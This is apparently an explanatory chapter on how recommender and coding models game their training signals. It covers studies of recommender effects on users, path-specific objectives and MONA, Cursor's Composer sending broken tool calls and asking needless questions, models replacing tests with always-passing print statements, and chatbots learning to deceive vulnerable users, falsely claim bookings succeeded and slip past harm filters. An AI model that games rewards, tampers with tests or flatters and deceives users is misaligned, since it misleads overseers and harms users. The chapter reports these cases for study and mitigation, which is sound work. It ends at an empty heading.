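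In most field experiments, changing what people were shown had little effect on their political opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews experiments on Facebook and Instagram that showed users less content from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarisation. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, deliberately skewed video recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and also found limited effects. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so these experiments can't rule out a change that takes months.

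A newer study found a larger effect and a reason earlier work might have missed it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. It had no significant effect on party identity or on *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

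Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following the activists after it was off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, like the 2020 one on Facebook and Instagram, can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm changed people earlier. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party identity may also need more than seven weeks to change.

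The longest of these experiments lasted six months and covered Facebook, Reddit and X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce hostility between parties. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, whereas in recent decades it has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a reduction of 2.1 points. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the team expects a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, since people who write posts would adapt too.

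These figures also bear on whether platforms have an incentive to polarise users. If polarised users were more engaged, calmer feeds should have reduced use. Daily use fell slightly, by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

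None of the field experiments tests whether a recommender has *learned* to change its users. They measure how much influence it has, mostly on politics, and that influence limits what it could gain. They provide little evidence about which users leave a platform, although that changed fastest in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. The accounts that X's users kept following come closest to a self-induced shift in a live product, because they determine what later feeds contain. But Gauthier and colleagues didn't test whether X's algorithm promoted those accounts because it would later gain from the change in users.

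### Leaving some effects out of the score

One remedy is to stop counting gains that come through changes in users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are an example. The paper's method scores an action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. Rewards through other causal paths still count.

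In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push that person into a river. Ordinary training leads the robot to push the person and take the short path. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as though the person had stayed put, which makes the short path worthless, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it still responds to what has happened. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but when the robot's equivalent is a system that can change people's tastes, nobody can list which changes to penalize.

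The team reran Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, treating readers' interests as delicate. To choose which recommenders to copy, the outer loop scored them as though interests had stayed at their starting point or had developed without the recommender's influence. Interests drifted more slowly, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed readers more of what they already liked.

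The simulated readers' interests drifted under every method because they became more interested in whatever they saw, even when recommendations were random. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call *stability* and consider hard to prove. The method also protects only what its designers have marked as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt left out readers' loyalty because they thought a recommender could fairly earn it with good service, and the mix of readers changed as fast as before.

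Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show what the score would have been if the learner had left the delicate part alone, so calculating it requires a simulation or further assumptions. Freezing a model of each user's tastes is simpler, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a frozen model would serve users badly if they became interested in politics on their own.

### Short horizons with human approval

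*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short horizon but relies on people for foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. In MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, based on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. A step that secretly prepares a later gain therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer also thinks it is a good idea.

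In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they checked the code thoroughly. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same feedback, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

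In another experiment, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. When trained with MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

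The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. For the loan task, the team replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, and the hidden signals came back. This is a serious restriction for a company that retrains on outcomes. A support desk could ask staff to approve each reply on its merits, but it would have to exclude reopened tickets from the approval score, even though they are the reason it collects live data. If a manager then chose model versions by their monthly scores, that would bring back an outer loop.

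MONA also can't prevent proxy gaming that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the answers a test expects or flattering the overseer. It may rule out good strategies that overseers don't understand well enough to approve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues therefore advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first. Their experiments covered code, simulated loans and a small grid world where the agent could block a camera, so the results don't show whether MONA would keep a recommender from changing its users.

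## Proxy gaming in a live product

A model can also raise its score without changing its users, by exploiting the way software turns their behaviour into a reward. The support assistant did this when it made tickets hard to reopen. Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People now usually say that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Closed tickets were a fair measure of solved problems until training began to reward the assistant for closing them.

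### Which proxies a learner can game

Goodhart's law doesn't specify which measures will break down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave an exact condition. They compare *policies*, which are complete ways of behaving, such as those of two versions of a model. Let J_proxy(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the proxy, and J_true(π) the total it would earn if the reward measured exactly what its makers want. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

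J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never score higher by choosing a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic only, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 to the owner and they are worth 2, so the proxy is hackable.

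Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning the attic on a random half of the days has a true reward of ½ and a proxy reward of ½, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all random policies count, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so almost any practical proxy for their work is hackable in this sense. Training may still never find a harmful policy, and the harm may be small if it does.

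*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a reference policy, and the proxy is hackable only if the policy with the highest proxy score earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a company that retrains a live product, the natural reference is the version its customers already use.

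### Errors, loops and tampering

Proxy gaming raises a model's score, while an ordinary error usually lowers it. If a coding assistant misreads a request and deletes the wrong function, for example, the user undoes the edit and the reward falls. But an error can turn into gaming if a faulty test happens to pass the bad code and training then makes similar code more common.

A feedback loop can also do damage without proxy gaming. The patrol software sent every officer to one district because it was trained on crime records that its recommendations had distorted, not because it was rewarded for finding crime there.

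*Reward tampering* means interfering with the mechanism that produces the reward. An assistant games the ticket count if it discourages customers from reopening tickets, and tampers with it if it edits the ticket database to mark them as closed. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models rewrite the tests that scored their code, and both learned to replace the checks with print statements that always passed. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward that accounted for the effects of tampering could in principle penalise it like any other behaviour.

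### How Cursor retrained Composer

One of the few first-hand accounts of proxy gaming in a live product comes from Cursor. Its model Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code for programmers. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how the company retrained Composer on users' reactions. Software in the code editor records how people respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of words) from these sessions into rewards. Cursor releases each retrained version if tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

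Cursor had previously trained Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated programmer is much harder to build, and live training avoids the need for one. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. He declined to describe the reward signal for Composer 2, a later model.

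In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share or number of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, although Cursor, with its traffic, could easily measure changes this small. A bigger concern is that kept edits and dissatisfied messages are both proxies for satisfaction. If Cursor counted the share of edits that users kept, a model could raise it by avoiding risky edits, which Composer once learned to do.

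The short cycle keeps the data *on-policy*, meaning they come from the version of the model that training is about to update. Cursor had already used this approach to train Tab, its autocomplete model, with a *policy-gradient* method. Such methods use the model's actions and the rewards that followed to estimate how a small change to the model would affect its average reward. After an update, the old actions no longer come from the current model, so estimates based on them can be wrong.

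Suppose an assistant's log shows that users prefer shorter explanations. One update makes the explanations shorter. If the company keeps training on the same log, further updates can make them shorter still, even after users would have started to complain, because the log contains none of those complaints. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding older data. They think it would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

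Collecting fresh data leaves processors idle while Cursor waits for users to react. Each request also gives only one attempt to learn from, whereas in a simulation a model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, and training can compare them. The live signal is noisier, so Cursor needs large batches of data for every update.

### Broken tool calls

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to send a deliberately broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as negative examples. Discarding them had created selective labels, and the model could influence which outcomes were missing from the training data.

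Cursor hasn't published the rewards, but invented ones show the incentive. Let a success earn +1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. If the model has a chance p of success, an honest attempt earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is below zero whenever p is below ½, so breaking the call pays on any task the model would probably fail.

Suppose users bring 1,000 tasks. The model has a 90% chance of success on each of 700 tasks and a 30% chance on each of the other 300.

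| What the model does | Tasks solved | Total reward | Success rate in the training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task | 720 | 440 | 72% |
| Breaks the call on the 300 hard tasks, and Cursor discards them | 630 | 560 | 90% |
| Breaks the call on the 300 hard tasks, and each one scores −1 | 630 | 260 | 63% |

When broken calls are discarded, the reward rises even though 90 fewer users get a working solution, which meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for reward hacking. Scoring a broken call at −1 removes the incentive to break calls, because an honest attempt then has a higher expected reward whenever its chance of success, p, is above zero.

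The model doesn't have to plan this. A discarded example has no effect on training, so training doesn't directly reward broken calls. But each time an honest attempt fails, training makes honest attempts at similar tasks less likely, which makes the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely.

The incentive to break the call can be stronger than the simple calculation suggests. Many training methods subtract the average reward, so that only better-than-average attempts become more likely. A discarded attempt in effect counts as an average one. In the first row of the table the average is 0.44, and an honest attempt beats it only if p is above 72%. Once the model breaks the call on all the hard tasks, the average of the remaining attempts is 0.8, and the threshold rises to 90%.

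Cursor had deliberately used similar arithmetic in Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted then earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model should show nothing when p is below 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, and users had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Showing nothing is a useful option for an autocomplete tool, but a programmer who has asked for a repair gains nothing from a broken call.

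### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, so the company couldn't treat every question as a failure. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

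With the same invented rewards as before, let a question cost c, and suppose that the reward ignores whatever happens after it. Asking earns −c and an attempt earns 2p − 1, so asking is worthwhile only when

p < (1 − c)/2.

If there is no penalty for questions, the model asks one whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Penalties of 0.2 and 0.6 lower that threshold to 40% and 20%, and a penalty of 1 stops questions altogether.

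No fixed penalty makes the model ask the right questions, though. With c = 0.2, it would ask about a difficult bug that it has a 20% chance of fixing, even if the user's answer couldn't help. It would not ask about a vague request with a 50% chance of success, even if one answer would raise that to 95%. Including the result of the later edit in the question's reward would solve this. If the answer raises the chance of success from p to q, the expected reward for asking is 2q − 1 − c, so asking is better than attempting the edit immediately only when q − p is greater than c/2. The model would then ask about the vague request and attempt the bug. To do this, the company has to connect each question with work that may come much later in the conversation.

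### Do real users make gaming harder?

Jackson and colleagues consider gaming a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any step between a user's action and the reward. They also think it is "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users who need working code will object, so every attempt at gaming becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but rewards seldom truly capture what users want, which is why gaming is possible.

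Composer's history supports the narrower claim that users make gaming harder when they notice the harm soon and their reaction enters the reward. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call could presumably see that something had gone wrong, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their reactions didn't affect training. Unnecessary questions are a smaller nuisance, and the reward didn't penalise them enough to stop Composer from asking them. Engineers had to correct the reward in both cases. A program that crashes on its first run meets both conditions, since Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. But users don't soon notice a security flaw in a program that runs well, so the edit stays in place and counts as a success. Users who switch to a competitor don't send a dissatisfied message either.

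Longer tasks will change this balance. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on an agent every few hours or less often, and to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should expose some failures that individual edits hide, but harmful behavior would also go uncorrected for longer. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that longer tasks will eventually require more time between updates.

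Developers can catch gaming in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks that required the model to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model found a deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found both workarounds with AI monitoring tools rather than through user complaints. Live training still has an advantage because, according to Cassano, a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation and try tricks there that it wouldn't use with real users.

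### Does closing one exploit end the gaming?

In the invented example, broken calls and unpenalised questions both earn 0 before the fix. The fix penalises only broken calls, so a model that no longer benefits from making them can switch to asking questions. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Composer did this. They also give no figures for broken calls before and after the fix, although *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of gaming state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

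Later versions developed other unwanted behaviours. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company watched for them during training and added rewards as needed, for example when the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. These cases involved different models and tasks, so they don't show that fixing one problem caused the next.

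In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeatedly patching rules stops a model from exploiting them. They built 72 simulated sets of social rules, including 32 based on real regulations with later amendments removed. In one, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply, and the model proposed buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the destination and skipping the last flight. Whenever the model found a successful exploit during training, the system wrote a rule against it and added it to the next prompt. The model still rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real institutions had closed.

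The team then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the simulations. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many of the added rules banned particular wording but not the underlying mechanism, so later strategies looked more compliant but worked in much the same way. Penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes.

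This setup encourages new exploits more strongly than most products would. A strategy received no reward if it broke an added rule and extra reward if it beat the previous best score, and a language model simulated the consequences. The results are good evidence that a long list of prohibitions can fail. Cursor fixed the broken calls differently, by changing the reward for that behaviour.

Other experiments found that one repair is often not enough. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) used an automated adversary to attack *rubrics*, the lists of criteria by which a model grades answers. After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, and a second round of repairs patched those. The repairs increased the share of affected tasks on which the honest answer scored higher, but only from 0.1% to 33%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong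 Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 coding-agent tasks in which three leading models, told to look for exploits, found them in 22% of the tasks. The same task often had several exploits, so blocking one could leave others open.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes an experiment that closely parallels Composer's broken calls. The experiment removed every successful hack from the training data without penalising it, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. The filter used perfect labels, but it counted an attempt as a hack only if the model had overwritten the tests and hadn't also solved the problem. It therefore let through failed hacks and correct solutions that came with an attempted hack, and training reinforced both. A stricter monitor that also removes suspicious attempts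 can help, but it discards some honest work.

A drop in gaming can also be misleading. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but they wrote new checks that their own code couldn't pass. After about ten training steps, they mostly went back to solving problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with the print statements, and gaming took over. Gaming returned sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to training. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly instead of returning to gaming. A company that sees gaming disappear should check whether honest work has become more rewarding or the model has only failed at gaming so far.

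Developers can sometimes suppress gaming while training continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, studied a coding model that showed effectively no gaming at first. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, it often exploited flaws in its tests, even though its instructions described the flaws and told it not to use them. Before this training, they had built a monitor of the model's internal activity using invented examples of cheating. When they used the monitor to guide training, gaming stayed near zero for twice as many steps, and the model solved more problems honestly. But they had anticipated this type of gaming, and a live product may produce a type that nobody has described. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another coding model, describes cleaning up the training environment beforehand and running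 audits throughout training.

### Training past the peak

Further training can do harm even if the model finds no new kind of exploit. In *over-optimisation*, the real result first improves as the proxy rises, then gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. This could have happened with Composer's questions, if the first ones cleared up ambiguous requests and later ones replaced edits that users needed.

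*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes over-optimisation from *overfitting*, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model can score well on new examples too, because it has become better at earning the proxy, so more test data with the same scoring rule won't reveal the problem. The true reward can also fall suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which it collapsed while the proxy continued to climb, and one study in which optimising imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

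Retraining gives developers a chance to correct the proxy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a *reward model*, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest language model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model to score well on it. A much larger reward model stood in for the human judges, so the team could measure the "true" score.

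The gap between the proxy and the true score shrank with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training the reward model on the preferences from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time. When the researchers instead continued from the latest model, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Starting from a blend of old and new versions worked better on average, but couldn't fix the worst runs.

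A product on a five-hour cycle could go through more than 30 versions in a week. If each version continues from the last, as is natural with such frequent updates, it uses the starting point that did worst in this experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps against each fixed reward model, while a live product can make a small change and then collect new reactions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly updated the reward model throughout training, because the reward model became less accurate as the trained model's answers changed.

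Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep old preferences is compatible with Cursor's use of fresh data, because the old and new data can train different models. A reward model can still learn from old comparisons which answers people dislike, including kinds that the current model no longer produces. The deployed model can then train on its own new answers, scored by that reward model.

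## When the measure is users' approval

Cursor trained Composer largely on what programmers did with the code it wrote. A company can also train a model on whether people liked its answers. This is tempting for a chatbot because most conversations have no tests or edits to measure success by, while users give their opinions for free. *Feedback gaming* is proxy gaming in which the proxy is people's approval and the learner gets it through flattery, deception or manipulation. For example, a support assistant games its feedback if it gets a thumbs up by falsely telling a customer that a refund is on its way.

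### How a reaction becomes a reward

In the older method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers usually pay annotators to choose the better of two answers and train a reward model on their choices. Users of a live product rarely compare two answers, so companies collect other signs of approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes five that Meta tried with people who chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a "love" emoji, a written comment, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. For most of these signals, the team trained a model to predict whether a reply would get that reaction, so that they could score replies no user had seen.

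A user's next message often contains more information than a click on a rating button. A customer who asks the same question twice probably didn't get an answer the first time. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as a judge, which rates each reply +1, −1 or 0 based on the user's reaction. The judge does this several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reaction contains a correction, for example that the assistant should have checked a file first, the judge also turns it into a short hint. The assistant's model then recalculates how likely each word of its original reply is, given the hint, and training moves the model towards the words that the hint made more likely.

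The experiments used three simulated users (a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher) who shared one small model. The model counted as trained once its first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row. That took an average of 10.3 sessions with votes and hints combined, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. The experiments did not test for gaming, and some of the users would have been easy to game. The simulated teaching assistant, for example, rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens, so padding could have satisfied it.

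Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the judge. Their method, *self-distillation*, asks how the model would have answered if it had already seen the user's next message. Each word of the original answer gets the score

log [ P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation) ].

In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO, the assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the model originally gave the word "water" a 40% chance, but gives it only 2% with the complaint in its context. The score is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3, so training makes the word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the model barely changes.

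The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark of answer quality and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a benchmark of instruction following. When the team used randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. The selected collection originally held about 20,000 conversations, but about 6,000 ended after one reply and so contained no reaction. This is another case of selective labels, because the training data leaves out both people who left satisfied and people who gave up.

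The method also adapts quickly to one person. After 200 exchanges with a simulated user, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 95% of the time. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted to the new ones. They acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant signals from adversarial ones, and that users may reward evasive or misleading answers. Their main experiments didn't test how often this happens.

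Two other methods are designed to learn more selectively from user feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into corrections that any good answer would have to satisfy, optional refinements, and content that offers nothing to learn. Corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a separate component learns when to apply the refinements. Trained on real conversations, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points on the instruction-following benchmark. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first checks whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict and scores it only if it is, which excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence.

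This kind of sorting removes a lot of noise, but it can't catch clear, relevant feedback that is wrong, as when a customer believes a false statement and replies that everything is now perfect.

### Why people reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list weaknesses that let a model game users' approval. People tend to like answers that agree with them. They also rate an answer before its consequences arrive, so they can approve of advice that later causes harm. They can't see everything the assistant does either. If a booking tool returns an error, for example, the customer learns of it only if the assistant reports it. Some people may also rate strategically to teach the model harmful behaviour, which is known as *data poisoning*. This is the only weakness on the list that requires bad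 intentions, and the paper mentions it but doesn't test it.

Each weakness needs a different fix. A company could ask users for a second rating a month later, or check each rating against the booking tool's log, but neither would stop people from preferring to hear that they are right.

Paid annotators share most of these weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal their opinions, worries and habits as they talk, and a product with a memory feature stores some of them. A model trained on users' approval can therefore learn different tricks for different people.

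### Training on simulated ratings

To test whether a model would learn such tricks, Williams and colleagues built a small version of the retraining cycle. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, and these users rated its replies. The best-rated conversations served as thumbs up and the worst-rated as thumbs down. KTO, a training method, then made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely, and the new version went into the next round. The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising. The simulated users started conversations from about 128,000 different situations across four settings.

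| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes support for it | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim that the booking succeeded, discourage the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
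| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoys it at first | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on harmful actions. KTO relies on chance variation in the model's replies instead of searching for new strategies, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

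The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short training horizon gave no protection. When the team tried horizons of up to ten steps, harm didn't increase much further, which they attribute to unstable training.

They also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful answer as good for the user and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. But it often included plans to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. A monitor could have caught those plans, but not if it looked only for openly harmful motives. The team had not trained the model on written reasoning, so these justifications came from training on the replies alone. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

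### Why a 2% minority is enough

Real users in a therapy-like conversation wouldn't all reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users in that setting into two groups. One group's background information suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. The other group's background suggested independence. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to treat everyone else properly. It also did this when it wasn't told that these users were gullible.

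In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable. They rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4, while the other 980 rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. Training for high ratings therefore leads the model to encourage the vulnerable users and give the others honest advice.

| What the model does | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 6.94 | 0 |
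| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 1,000 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 7.04 | 20 |

Encouraging everyone would drastically lower the model's score, so ordinary users' ratings protect ordinary users. They don't protect the 20 vulnerable users, because the model can treat the two groups differently. Each time it gives a vulnerable user honest advice, it loses 5 points, and no one else's rating makes up for that.

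The model doesn't have to be certain that a user is vulnerable for encouragement to score higher than honest advice. If the user is vulnerable with probability q, encouragement scores 9q + 2(1 − q) on average and honest advice scores 4q + 7(1 − q), so encouragement scores higher whenever q is above one half. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise q above one half. One remark would seldom be enough, but a long history of conversations might be. A model with this threshold would also encourage some people who aren't vulnerable but resemble those who are.

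In the example, a company that looked at average ratings would see a rise from 6.94 to 7.04 and release the new version. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful reply. A stored set of test questions would do even worse, because it might never contain the cue that sets off the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Attackers usually create backdoors, but here ordinary training on ratings produced one.

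The team checked whether standard tests would detect the problem, using two benchmarks of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. The behaviour mostly remained, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The benchmark scores improved, however, so the therapy model looked safer than before while still encouraging vulnerable users. The safety examples presumably resembled the benchmarks more than they resembled those users' conversations.

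The other remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove it from training if the assistant had behaved harmfully. The team tried filters based on a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also used the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them, much as Cursor did with Composer's broken calls. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

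In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The model thus avoided a bad rating for admitting an error without telling a lie that the filter would catch. This tactic may also be harder to discover than a false claim, because a traveller who has changed their mind may never complain, while one without a ticket will find out at the airport.

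In therapy-style talk and political questions, the filter recognised and removed most of the harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce them. It was trained only on borderline cases that the filter had passed. Suppose the filter removes everything above 2 on a five-point harm scale, and vulnerable users rate replies at level 2 higher than replies at level 1. Training on the remaining replies still favours level 2 over level 1. If the model extends that pattern, it will start writing replies at levels 3 and 4. The filter keeps those out of the next round's data, but the remaining level-2 replies continue to train the model towards more harmful ones.

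The same filtering model could be used as a detector after training. It detected the blatant behaviour in therapy-style talk and political questions but often missed subtle steering in the other two settings. The check also has to use conversations like those in training, because others would lack the cues. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained the model can run this check, since outsiders don't have the conversations.

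### Human evaluators who approved wrong answers

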